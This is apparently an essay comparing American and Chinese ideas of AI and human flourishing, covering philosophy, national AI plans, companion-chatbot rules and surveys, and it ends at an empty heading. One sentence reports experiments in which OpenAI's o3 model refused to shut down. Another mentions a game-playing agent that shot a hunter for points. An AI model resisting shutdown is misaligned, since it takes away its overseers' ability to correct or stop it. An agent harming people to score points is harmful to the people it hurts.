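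Researchers choose the domains, and people rate their own lives in each one. The widower could report both more happiness and weaker relationships, and his answers would not show which matters more. VanderWeele and Teubner think that people in nearly all cultures value the six domains. Even if they are right, people could weigh the domains very differently.

VanderWeele and Teubner sort AI products by their likely effects. They consider search, travel planning, statistical analysis and robotic surgery mostly good or harmless. Tools that teach social skills to autistic children, or that support counselling, may help up to a point and then do harm if people use them to avoid each other. They consider companion chatbots mostly harmful and think companies should stop developing most or all of them. In one survey they cite, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly.

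VanderWeele and Teubner accept that AI companions may relieve loneliness for a while, but argue that they take time away from meeting people and create unrealistic expectations of friends and partners, so that users become worse at real relationships. They call these long-term effects likely but not proven, and want randomised trials of AI products. Stopping nearly all companions is a strong proposal to make before those trials. A liberal would also object that adults may choose their own company. VanderWeele and Teubner answer that someone who loses the ability to be a friend also leaves other people with fewer friends, which a liberal who cares about harm to others can't simply dismiss.

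They argue for caution in general because many of AI's benefits are instrumental, while many of its threats are to things that matter in themselves. An AI-planned itinerary saves an hour, for example, while a weakened friendship is a loss in its own right. The distinction is not sharp, because health is one of their five ends and a surgical robot improves it about as directly as an AI companion damages a friendship.

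The list of domains also changes with its purpose. Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* describes a Harvard project that judges AI by planetary, physical and mental, financial and material, relational, community, and spiritual well-being. Compared with the questionnaire, this list adds the planet and drops happiness and character as separate domains. A data centre's energy use, which is easy to miss on the questionnaire, would matter a great deal here.

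### Confucian roles and relationships

VanderWeele counts relationships as one of six domains of flourishing, while many Confucians think that a person cannot become fully human without them. The central Confucian virtue is *ren*. Bertrand (2026) explains in *What's left for us after AI?* that translators render it as both "benevolence" and "humaneness" because the two are one idea in Chinese. People first develop *ren* within the family, as children, siblings and parents. Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, taught that people should love their families, care about other people and appreciate things, with a different kind of concern for each.

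Mencius also described what a good life contains. He said that a gentleman has three joys: his parents are alive and his brothers are well, he has done nothing to be ashamed of before Heaven or other people, and he can teach the most talented people of his time. Mencius said that ruling the world is not one of these joys, and he did not list wealth either. But he wanted rulers to make sure people had enough to live on, because he thought that people without a secure living rarely have a steady heart.

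Confucians do not leave the judgement entirely to the individual, because roles bring duties that nobody chose. Confucius complains in the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings, that people think they are good children if they keep their parents fed. People feed their dogs and horses too, he says, so without respect there is no difference. By this standard, a machine that feeds and entertains the widower might meet his needs, but his daughter would still not have done her part, and both of them would be worse off for it.

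In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), Joseph Chan, a political theorist who taught for many years at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the state may promote particular goods, such as family ties and virtue, when it can give reasons that people outside the Confucian tradition could accept. But it should not impose Confucianism as a complete doctrine, because people in modern societies disagree too much about how to live. Chan also supports human rights, partly as a fallback for when relationships break down. He would let the state do more than Rawls would, but unlike Vermeule, he requires public reasons for each policy. A city that followed Chan could pay for AI that helps families look after their elderly relatives, though he does not discuss that example.

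Confucian thinkers, not all of them Chinese, disagree about AI. Li Chenyang counts it among the things people should appreciate and use, and might give it a higher moral standing if it learned to make ethical decisions. Gan Chunsong worries that AI and biotechnology will weaken a society held together by kinship. If conscious machines are unavoidable, he wants them to be capable of family affection. Stephen Angle, an American scholar of Confucianism, suggests that AI could help people reflect on their conduct and become better.

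### Gardeners, seabirds and useless trees

Daoists value simplicity and following the natural course of things, and many are suspicious of the Confucian emphasis on duty. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, tells of an old gardener who waters his vegetables with jars of water he hauls up from a well. A passing follower of Confucius describes a device that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows about it but says he would be ashamed to use it, because people who use machines acquire a "machine-heart", a scheming and calculating mind.

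By this standard, a tool can do what its user wants and still fail by changing the user's character. But the *Zhuangzi* doesn't plainly endorse the gardener. Later in the story, Confucius dismisses him for tending to what is inside him and neglecting what is outside, a passage that people who quote the story against technology usually leave out.

Another story in the book concerns who should judge what is good for someone. The marquis of Lu welcomes a rare seabird with the wine, music and feast of meat that he would enjoy himself. As a result, the bird is terrified, eats nothing and dies within three days. The story seems to support letting people choose their own good, though a Daoist has less reason than a liberal to trust their choices. A year of evenings with a companion product may have shaped what the widower wants.

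The *Zhuangzi* also describes a huge tree that survives because its wood is too poor for carpenters to cut. Bertrand uses this story to question the fear that AI will make people useless, which depends on the idea that people are valuable only if they are useful. The story offers some comfort to a translator who has lost her sense of purpose to AI, but less if she has lost her income.

Religious Daoists can reach very different conclusions about whether to welcome AI. Gai Fei, who writes from that tradition, hopes superintelligent machines could help people in their old quest for immortality, and imagines "digital celestials" joining the immortals. The philosopher Robin Wang thinks a Daoist should ask whether AI brings people closer to the Dao, the natural order of things, or cuts them off from nature.

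### What official phrases leave open

The Chinese Communist Party borrows from these traditions and from Marxism, but it has its own vocabulary. Its leaders have called for "people-centred" development since 2015. The Chinese phrase uses *renmin*, the people as a political body whose interests the Party claims to represent. An older phrase, also translated as "people-centred" or "people-oriented", uses *ren*, meaning human beings (a different word from the virtue *ren*, though they sound the same). A system could serve the people in the first sense, by the Party's account, and still be bad for the widower.

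Official writing about AI seldom gives more detail about what the phrase requires. *Balancing capability and responsibility* (Huang and Wang, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes China's approach as people-centred and guided by "AI for good, fairness and inclusiveness, and collaborative governance". These principles are so broad that the maker of almost any AI product could probably claim to follow them.

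*Common prosperity* is more specific. In a 2021 speech, Xi Jinping, China's leader, said that it means prosperity for everyone, in cultural as well as material life, but not equal incomes, and he warned against welfare that rewards laziness. An AI boom that enriched only the owners of companies would therefore fall short of it. If one plan would raise average incomes by 10% and poor households' incomes by 1%, while another would raise both by 4%, the second would presumably fit common prosperity better. But the principle doesn't specify how large the first plan's average gain would have to be to outweigh its smaller gain for the poor.

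*Harmony* can mean airing disagreement or suppressing it. A speaker in the *Zuo zhuan*, an ancient chronicle, compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients, and says a good minister likewise tells the ruler what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, made a "harmonious society" an official goal in the 2000s, and Chinese internet users began to joke that censors had "harmonised" deleted posts. An AI system could promote harmony in the chronicle's sense by bringing complaints to officials' attention, or in the joke's sense by deleting them.

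The American phrase is no clearer. The 2024 Republican platform called for AI development rooted in "Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) points out that Trump had not explained what this meant, and suggests the Vatican and the Chicago school of economics as possible sources. The two would disagree about the widower. A Chicago economist would probably take his willingness to pay as good evidence that the chatbot benefits him. Pope Leo XIV, whom Thayer quotes, says the essence of humanity is a "capacity for relationship and love", so he would want to know how the chatbot affects that capacity.

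Trump's order of January 2025, which led to the AI Action Plan, names human flourishing as an aim alongside economic competitiveness and national security, without ranking the three. The magazine Domino Theory notes that the phrase "human flourishing" does not seem to appear in the major AI documents of Trump's first term, and says it is unclear how far Christian morality shapes his technology policy, if at all. It suggests Xi's "community of shared destiny" as the Chinese counterpart. That seems a poor match, because Xi's phrase is mainly about how countries should relate to each other and has little to do with how a person should live.

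### Living Chinese philosophers on AI

Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, ranks the continuation of human life highest. He takes this from *shengsheng*, an idea in the ancient *Book of Changes* that means roughly "life producing life". On his reading, people invent things to secure a future, so nobody should build a technology that could destroy the species or civilisation.

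Zhao also rejects the idea that each person may define what it is to be human, and blames that idea for the pursuit of AI and gene editing. He argues that choices that make sense for each individual can add up to disaster for everyone. He and Vermeule both oppose the idea behind the sentence from *Casey*, though Vermeule appeals to the moral purpose of law and Zhao to survival.

Zhao is best known in the AI debate for arguing against giving AI human values. nfultz (2026), a forum user who posted an English version of part of a talk that Zhao gave in June 2025, quotes him as saying that "Human nature is selfish, greedy, and cruel." His argument runs roughly as follows:

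1. People's desires and values have caused most of the conflict in history.
2. An AI that learned to be like people would acquire those desires and values.
3. An AI without them would have no motive to do harm.
4. Therefore, aligning AI with human values makes it more dangerous.

The second step is the weakest. Engineers can train a system on what people judge to be right rather than on how people behave, as the researchers with the artificial conscience did, and most people judge cruelty to be wrong. The third step also needs qualifying, because a system without desires still has an objective. The game-playing agent shot the hunter for points without hating him. Zhao makes a better case when he points out that people's values conflict, and that an AI with one group's values might oppose everyone else.

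Zhao earlier wrote that only self-aware AI would be a mortal threat, and that game-playing programs, self-driving cars and AI doctors were simply useful. But Thayer cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down, which is worrying whether or not o3 is self-aware. Zhao now sounds more alarmed. In a notice for his interview with Guangming Daily, *光明日报专访赵汀阳* (2026), he says of AI that the wolf has really come.

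Zhao also fears that if machines meet every need, people will no longer need each other and will gradually lose interest in each other. He has said that "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates", in Bertrand's translation. VanderWeele and Teubner make a similar point about AI companions, but Zhao applies it to all services, not only chatbots.

In Bertrand's translation, Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, says that humanity's biggest problem is "the machinization of humans", not machines becoming like humans. By that standard, software that makes a warehouse worker move like a robot is a failure even if the worker is well paid. The idea resembles the gardener's machine-heart, but it also resembles Marx's account of factory work, so it need not come from ancient China.

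Zhu Songchun, the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, hopes to give machines a heart, according to Bertrand. The Chinese word for heart, *xin*, covers both feeling and thinking, including telling right from wrong. Zhao, who like Zhu works in Beijing and draws on classical Chinese ideas, thinks an AI with human emotions and values would be a terrible mistake.

Other Chinese writers emphasise what people lose when they stop doing things themselves. Wang (2026), in *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* ("When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?"), a piece for the overseas edition of the Party's newspaper, compares relying on AI's answers to eating bread that somebody else has chewed, which provides nutrition but does not build muscle and bone. Wang and Zhang, in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, want AI to leave people with uses of their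 own. Their phrase for people's uses is also the Chinese title of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. They also appeal to traditional principles such as letting the Dao govern technique. The tree in the *Zhuangzi* fits poorly with their view, since it does well by having no use.

Bertrand presents Chinese thought as a different starting point from a Western debate that ties being human to intelligence. This is partly right, since *ren* does not depend on being clever. But Thayer and VanderWeele, drawing on American and Christian sources, also put relationships near the centre of a good life. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* reports that many Chinese philosophers, like many Western commentators, worry about declining autonomy and free will. Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and intelligent governance in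 the AI era"), combines "Eastern wisdom" with the ideas of the German sociologist Max Weber and a call for a new Renaissance.

The table lists AI uses that each account would give reason to favour or resist. An asterisk marks an inference that the account's defenders do not make in the works described above.

| Account | Would favour | Would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal (Rawls, Laukkonen and colleagues) | Assistants that pursue aims set by the user | Systems that manipulate or deceive users* |
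| American conservative (Thayer) | Medical diagnosis, precision farming, Bible translation | Companions that replace relationships, flattering chatbots, automation that costs parents their jobs |
| Technologist (Altman, Andreessen, Amodei) | Scientific and medical research, automation that raises output | Few uses as such; Andreessen objects mainly to delay |
| Harvard research (VanderWeele and Teubner) | Search, statistical analysis, robotic surgery | Most companion chatbots, tools that do pupils' homework |
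| Confucian (Mencius, Chan) | Tools that help families look after each other* | Machines that take over children's duties to their parents* |
| Daoist (*Zhuangzi*) | Tools that leave people unhurried and adapt to how they differ* | Apps that score every hour for productivity* |
| Communist Party | Uses that spread gains to poorer regions* | Uses that enrich a few people or threaten public order* |
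| Zhao | Useful machines without self-awareness, such as AI doctors | Self-aware AI, AI with human desires and emotions |
| Liu | Machines that take over repetitive work* | Software that makes people work like machines* |

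## Do the two governments point AI at different tasks?

In 2025 each government published a long document about what it wants from AI. These documents are more informative than broad phrases like "human flourishing" and "people-centred" because officials had to name particular tasks and, in China's case, set targets.

### Two plans from the summer of 2025

The American document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), came first, in July. Trump had commissioned it in January through *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of its recommendations are about getting more and better American AI, rather than what to do with it. It recommends that agencies repeal rules that slow AI down, free up federal land for data centres, expand the electricity grid and bring chip-making back to the United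 States. It also recommends that the Department of Commerce help companies sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications.

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out AI Plus a month later in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It organised the programme by use, with specific requests in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Under livelihoods, for example, the State Council wants AI to help doctors with diagnosis, tutor pupils, support elder care and provide "emotional comfort and companionship".

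The State Council also wants more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It does not say what the percentages are measured against. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, home appliances and wearables, so people could bring China much closer to the target just by replacing their old phones. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the goal as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy, which is much more than the State Council set as its target.

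Both governments rely on proxies for the benefits they want from AI. Trump's order treats global AI dominance as a means to flourishing, competitiveness and security, and the Action Plan predicts that winning the race will bring all three. This prediction has some merit, since a richer country can afford more medicine and a country that depends on a rival's technology is less secure. But the United States could lead the world in chips while its people became lonelier, and the plan has no measure of flourishing that would show this. China's adoption target has the same weakness. If the 75-year-old widower spends his evenings talking to a companion chatbot, he counts as an adopter whether or not he still sees his daughter.

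### Where the lists overlap

The table compares the two plans by task. The American entries draw partly on the full list of recommended actions in the copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) held in AGORA, a database of AI policy.

| Area | AI Plus | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Models for scientific research, shared datasets, work on quantum technology and 6G | Automated laboratories, shared datasets, genome sequencing of life on federal land |
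| Production | AI at every stage of manufacturing; farm robots, drones and crop breeding | Robots, drones and self-driving cars; AI standards for energy and farming |
| Work | AI training; support for uses of AI that create jobs | AI training; rapid retraining for workers who lose their jobs |
| Health | Health assistants for everyone, help with diagnosis | Places to test AI tools, national standards for AI in health care |
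| Education | AI study partners and virtual teachers | AI skills, preparation for trades such as electrical work |
| Old age and loneliness | Elder care, emotional companionship | Nothing specific |
| Environment | Monitoring of air, water and soil; support for the carbon market | Faster environmental reviews for construction |
| State power | Public security warnings, online monitoring, national security | Military and intelligence uses, cyber defence |
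| Other countries | Help for poorer countries, a central role for the UN | Exports to allies, stricter export controls |

Both governments want economic growth, scientific discovery, a skilled workforce and national power. The American plan aims for "global military preeminence". According to Janes, a defence publisher, China's new five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous systems. The first few rows of the table show little sign that one country uses AI for wealth and the other for harmony.

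The plans differ more on jobs. The White House promises that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it, but its main proposals are to study what happens to the labour market and retrain people who lose out. The State Council wants officials to intervene earlier, by steering resources for innovation towards areas that could create many jobs. It also wants AI agents to be used for dangerous work and in jobs that employers can't fill. Neither government says how many lost jobs would count as failure.

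The absence of a task from a government's plan is weak evidence that the government has given it up. The State Council wants AI to teach, while the White House mostly wants people to learn about AI. But American schools don't need a federal plan to buy an AI tutor, and Hamilton County was already using Khanmigo. On surveillance, the Action Plan has no counterpart to China's request for public security warnings, and it criticises Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition. Yet the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's contractual ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

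Care for older people is the clearest difference between the lists. The State Council mentions it under both consumption and livelihoods, and hopes AI will help in "weaving interpersonal relationships". The White House says nothing comparable. It might reply that loneliness matters but a government shouldn't decide which comforts people need.

### Is it neutral to let buyers choose?

The White House wants the government to create conditions in which "private-sector-led innovation can flourish". If enough widowers want companions, somebody will sell them. The argument for calling this arrangement neutral goes roughly as follows:

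1. A government is neutral about the good life if it does not favour some people's goals over others'.
2. In a market, companies make whatever people will pay for, regardless of why they want it.
3. Therefore, a government that leaves task choice to the market favours nobody's goals.

The second step is partly right. A market can serve the man who counts blades of grass and the missionary who translates the Bible without any official having to rank their lives. Buyers also know things about themselves that a ministry doesn't. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. The free-market R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praises the Trump administration for moving away from the "fear-based, over-regulatory vision" of the Biden years.

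But demand in a market is measured in dollars, and some people have far more dollars than others. Suppose a company has the staff to build only one of two AI agents, which would cost the same to make and would each attract 10,000 customers. One agent manages the diaries of executives who earn $400,000 a year, each of whom would pay $400 for it, or 0.1% of a year's income. The other checks on retired people who live on $20,000 a year, each of whom would pay $200, or 1%. The company would take in $4 million from the executives and $2 million from the pensioners, so it builds the diary agent, even though the pensioners would give up ten times as large a share of their income.

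This shows that markets give some people's wants more weight than others'. It does not prove that the pensioners would benefit more, because share of income is only a rough measure of how much somebody wants something. The policy may be neutral in intention, in Patten's sense, but its effects favour the goals of people with money.

A defender can say that the problem is the distribution of income. If the pensioners have too little, the government should give them cash and let them decide whether to spend it on an AI agent. Rawls would have some sympathy with this. It is a good answer if the pensioners receive the cash, but the Action Plan does not propose giving it to them.

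The defender can also point out that software costs little to copy, so both agents will probably exist soon. That seems plausible for chatbots, but less so for care robots or clinical trials, which stay expensive. Finally, planners have biases too. A ministry may listen to large companies and leave a poor village as badly served as it would be under a market. That is a reason not to call planning neutral, but it doesn't make the market neutral.

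Prices also leave out the effects on people outside the sale. The widower pays for his companion and the company profits, but his daughter has no say, even if he stops calling her.

Both governments combine state support with markets. The White House favours particular industries by offering land for data centres and support for chip factories. China's leaders want the market to play "the decisive role in resource allocation", according to EUCLERA's translation of the country's new plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The State Council lists companionship apps partly as a consumer product and hopes for more "emotional consumption". Unless the state pays for these apps, poor widowers in rural Gansu may be no better able to afford them than those in Ohio.

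### How stable are a country's stated aims?

The Action Plan is one administration's document, and earlier administrations wanted different things. In 2022, two researchers published a computer-assisted comparison of AI policy documents from roughly 2016 to 2021, including 16 from the United States, four from China's national government and 28 from Chinese provinces and cities.

Their main tool was a score called tf-idf, which picks out the words that are unusually typical of a document. In its basic form, the score multiplies how often a word occurs in the document by the logarithm of how rare it is elsewhere:

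tf-idf = (occurrences of the word ÷ all words in the document) × ln(number of documents in a collection ÷ number that contain the word)

If "innovation" makes up 1% of the words in a plan and appears in one in 100 documents in a general collection, it scores 0.01 × ln(100), or about 0.046. The word "and" may be three times as common in the plan, but it appears in every document, so it scores 0.03 × ln(1), which is zero.

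The researchers listed the 20 highest-scoring words in each document. Seven words appeared on the lists for at least three-quarters of the Chinese national documents, while no word appeared on that share of the American lists. The researchers concluded that the Chinese documents were more consistent. That is probably right, but the test made it easier for the Chinese documents to look consistent. A word needed to appear on only three Chinese lists to reach the three-quarters threshold, compared with 12 American lists, and the American documents came from three administrations and from Congress.

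The local Chinese documents are better evidence of uniformity. The researchers found more than 400 close matches between them and a 2017 national action plan. Shenzhen and the Nansha district had copied a whole section on health-care research. Local officials could have agreed with the plan, but they could also have wanted to show loyalty without much effort.

The American documents changed with each president. Under Barack Obama, officials stressed diversity among the people who develop AI and benefit from it. In Trump's first term, words such as "American" and "leadership" became more common in some documents, and ethical terms became rarer. Joe Biden's administration brought diversity and ethics back, but also described AI much more openly as a contest of values with China. The 2025 Action Plan tells the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and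 climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

All three presidents relied heavily on private companies and wanted the United States to lead. These shared positions are a better starting point for identifying lasting American aims than the current president's statements about ideology. China had no change of ruling party in those years, so no one can tell from its documents which of its aims would survive one.

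### An AI companion under each plan

The two sets of aims are easier to compare when applied to one product. The numbers in the illustration below are invented, and neither government has assessed such a product.

A company designing an AI companion for people over 70 is considering a feature that, after a while, suggests calling a relative and offers to place the call. In a trial, the feature cuts the average time spent with the companion from 120 minutes an evening to 90 and raises calls to family from one a week to two, but 5% of subscribers find it annoying and cancel.

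| | By the aims of AI Plus | By the aims of the AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What officials would measure | How many older people use it, including in villages; whether it supports care and family ties | Sales, exports, and whether it makes care workers more productive |
| What they would permit | Companionship, health advice, help for carers | Nearly anything an adult chooses to buy |
| What they would forbid | Unsafe or untrustworthy systems, threats to public security | Little in advance, apart from malicious uses |

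The State Council wants to strengthen relationships, which is a reason to include the feature. But an official who has to reach 90% adoption has a reason to leave it out, because every cancelled subscription makes the target harder to reach, and an extra call to a daughter doesn't count toward it.

Under the Action Plan, the company decides whether to include the feature. The lost subscriptions are a reason to drop it, but the company could also advertise to daughters, who may pay more for a companion that reminds their fathers to call. If enough daughters do, the American company would include the feature without any official asking for it. Either plan could therefore lead to either product, depending on which measure the people in charge care about most.

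### The rules now in force

China has since adopted rules for this kind of product. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They do not apply to customer service, work assistants or educational tools without such interaction.

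Like AI Plus, the rules support companions for older people. In the full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese, article 6 encourages providers to expand this use in an orderly way. Under article 10, providers may not make it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. Article 8 bans flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also bans content that goes against "core socialist values".

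A Chinese widower using an AI companion would have to give the provider any necessary information, such as an emergency contact, who might well be his daughter. If he talked for more than two hours without a break, the companion would have to remind him of the time. If he seemed dependent, it would have to remind him prominently that he was talking to an AI. If he was clearly suicidal or was losing a lot of money, the provider would have to step in and alert his emergency contact.

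A draft from December 2025 would also have banned companions that imitate an older user's relatives. The regulators removed this ban, so the final rules do not specifically prevent a company from selling the widower an imitation of his late wife. The final rules are stricter than the draft about children, though. They ban virtual relatives and partners for everyone under 18, while the draft allowed emotional companions for minors if a guardian agreed.

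In the United States, most legislation on AI companions has come from the states. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it requires providers to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and tell them regularly that they are talking to an AI. This notice must appear at the start and then every three hours, so someone who chats for two hours each evening would see it only at the start of each chat. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the notice for adults only if a reasonable person might otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human.

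MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that about a dozen states had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-year. Many of them focus on children. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the laws of California, Oregon and Washington as a new framework for chatbots' interactions with minors, although Oregon's and Washington's don't take effect until January 2027. An article in Just Security argues that the United States should learn from China and treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age.

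In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) ("Value embedding and procedural defence"), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the New York and California laws treat AI as a value-neutral tool and users as rational people who can look after themselves, with the state intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Xin says Chinese regulators instead see users as vulnerable members of families and communities, and require companies to build values into their products.

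The description fits much of the text of the laws, but "value-neutral" is the wrong name for the American approach. Letting the widower decide how much to chat reflects the high value liberals place on autonomy. Xin also compares China's draft, before the final changes, with American laws that had already been through a legislature. Some Californians had wanted rules closer to China's, and the state's bill originally required companies to stop chatbots from giving minors unpredictable rewards that encourage more use. Legislators dropped that provision after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction. They also dropped independent audits, which business groups had opposed.

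China's rules cover more, but their fines are small. The highest is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and it applies only when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. New York can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Ten days of violations could cost a company $150,000, five times the Chinese maximum. But Chinese regulators can also shut a service down, which would worry most companies more than either fine. Injured Californians can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

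### From plans to practice

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. The plan keeps the six fields of AI Plus and adds tasks for the years to 2030, such as forecasting the output of new energy sources and helping local clinics with diagnosis. It still lists companionship apps under consumption. The government also wants to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

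Observers disagree about how ambitious the plan is. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies. The text supports both readings. The planners want research breakthroughs and rapid adoption in industry, but they want officials to introduce language models into government work in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". According to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the government's annual work report also called for large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors.

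Neither AI Plus nor the Action Plan includes a budget that divides money between uses such as elder care and weapons. According to Caixin, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models as of 10 March 2026, but such rankings don't show what people use the models for. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that planners' enthusiasm doesn't guarantee success.

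China's earlier AI targets give some reason for caution. The national goal for 2020 was a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan, and the provinces' own goals added up to more than twice that. One estimate put the industry's size in 2019 at 57 billion yuan. Hunan seems to have reached its goal of 10 billion yuan a year early, but Heilongjiang, a poorer north-eastern province with a goal of 5 billion, lacked the research capacity, infrastructure and investment it needed. A national target can therefore have very different results in different provinces.

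Many people also use AI companions without any government asking them to. The Action Plan doesn't mention companions, but most American teenagers have tried one. In China, a 2025 survey by the social app Soul found that nearly 40% of the young people in its sample used AI for emotional companionship every day. Soul has a commercial interest in the subject and its sample may not be typical, so the two figures can't show which country uses companions more. Xin cites an estimate that by July 2025, 337 companion apps worldwide were making money and consumers had spent a total of $221 million on them.

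These surveys cover young people, while the State Council's hopes for AI companionship are largely about older people. China Daily quotes a Chinese official as saying that older people's use of AI companions is growing, but gives no figure in its account of the new rules. If teenagers are the main users, China will have promoted the technology for lonely older people but ended up mostly regulating its use by teenagers.

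Sometimes the company chooses the task before the government does. Guangdong's 2018 AI plan included working with the technology company Tencent on medical imaging. Tencent had already released a tool for detecting oesophageal cancer in 2017, so the officials were at least partly writing down what Tencent was already doing.

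## Do people in the two countries, and the models built there, express different values?

A government's plan for AI can differ from what its people want, so researchers have also surveyed Americans and Chinese people. More recently, they have asked AI models from both countries moral questions. The two populations answer differently, though people within each country also disagree a lot. The models differ much less than the people do on private morality, but they differ clearly on politics.

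### Control and connection

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on a distinction in cultural psychology between two models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to shape them, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research had found the independent model more common among European Americans and the interdependent model more common among Chinese people, with African Americans combining the two. Ge and colleagues predicted that European Americans would care more about controlling AI and Chinese people more about feeling connected to it.

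They first tested the distinction in a pilot study with 373 people. Participants chose among seven pictures of a person and an environment, joined by arrows of different sizes, to show which should ideally influence the other. Scores ranged from 1, where the environment strongly influences the person, to 7, where the person strongly influences the environment. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

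The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one imaginary AI system, such as one that manages a home, helps pupils learn or protects endangered species. They rated how important it is for people to have control over what the AI does, and to have "a sense of connection" with it. They also made nine choices between pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with feelings and one without. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

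| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Would prefer AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Would prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Would prefer AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

Both predictions held, but the groups differed only slightly on control. The Chinese participants still rated control well above the middle of the scale, and about as highly as connection. Group membership explained about 5% of the variation in answers about control, 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. It is therefore a poor predictor of how much control somebody wants, and a better predictor of whether they like the idea of a machine with feelings.

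The results for African Americans also make it harder to generalize about "American values". On connection, the two American groups differed by about 0.5 points, more than two-fifths of the gap between European Americans and Chinese participants. A study that recruited only white Americans would have made the two countries look more different than they are.

The samples were small and not very alike. The Chinese participants averaged 32 years old and 70% were men, while the European Americans averaged 40 and 46% were men. About a third of the Chinese recruits failed attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The differences in preferences remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the people who had failed the checks. But a sample this young provides little evidence about the older people whom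 the State Council hopes AI companions will help. Ge and colleagues also say they don't know whether these preferences predict how people actually deal with AI.

### Hopes and fears

Larger surveys have used simpler questions. Two of the newest, both published in September 2026, covered 37 countries each. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that optimism outweighs concern overall, but that people in Western countries worry a lot. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. Neither finding is specifically about the United States and China.

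Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed with statements about AI, such as that products using it "make me excited" or "make me nervous". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Chinese figures that Ipsos supplied. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to help them get things done faster, compared with 56% across all the countries. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their own job better, compared with an average of 40%, while Chinese respondents were among the more hopeful about jobs.

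Americans were still pessimistic about AI a year later. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, found that Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons were all more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most other countries.

Young Americans worry more about AI than young Chinese people do, but this is not simply a difference between West and East. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) compares members of Generation Z, people born from about the late 1990s, in 33 countries. In 2025, 40% of those in the United States called the dangers of AI "very serious", as did 40% in India and 39% in Indonesia. The share in China was far lower.

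Hopes and fears also depend on what people expect to happen, so they can differ between people who share the same values. A lorry driver in Ohio who expects AI to take his job and one in Henan who expects it to make his job easier may care equally about having work. Both may be right about what will happen, if their employers and governments treat them differently. Of the evidence so far, the questions about control and connection come closer to measuring values, because respondents said what they would ideally want.

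### American opinion and American policy

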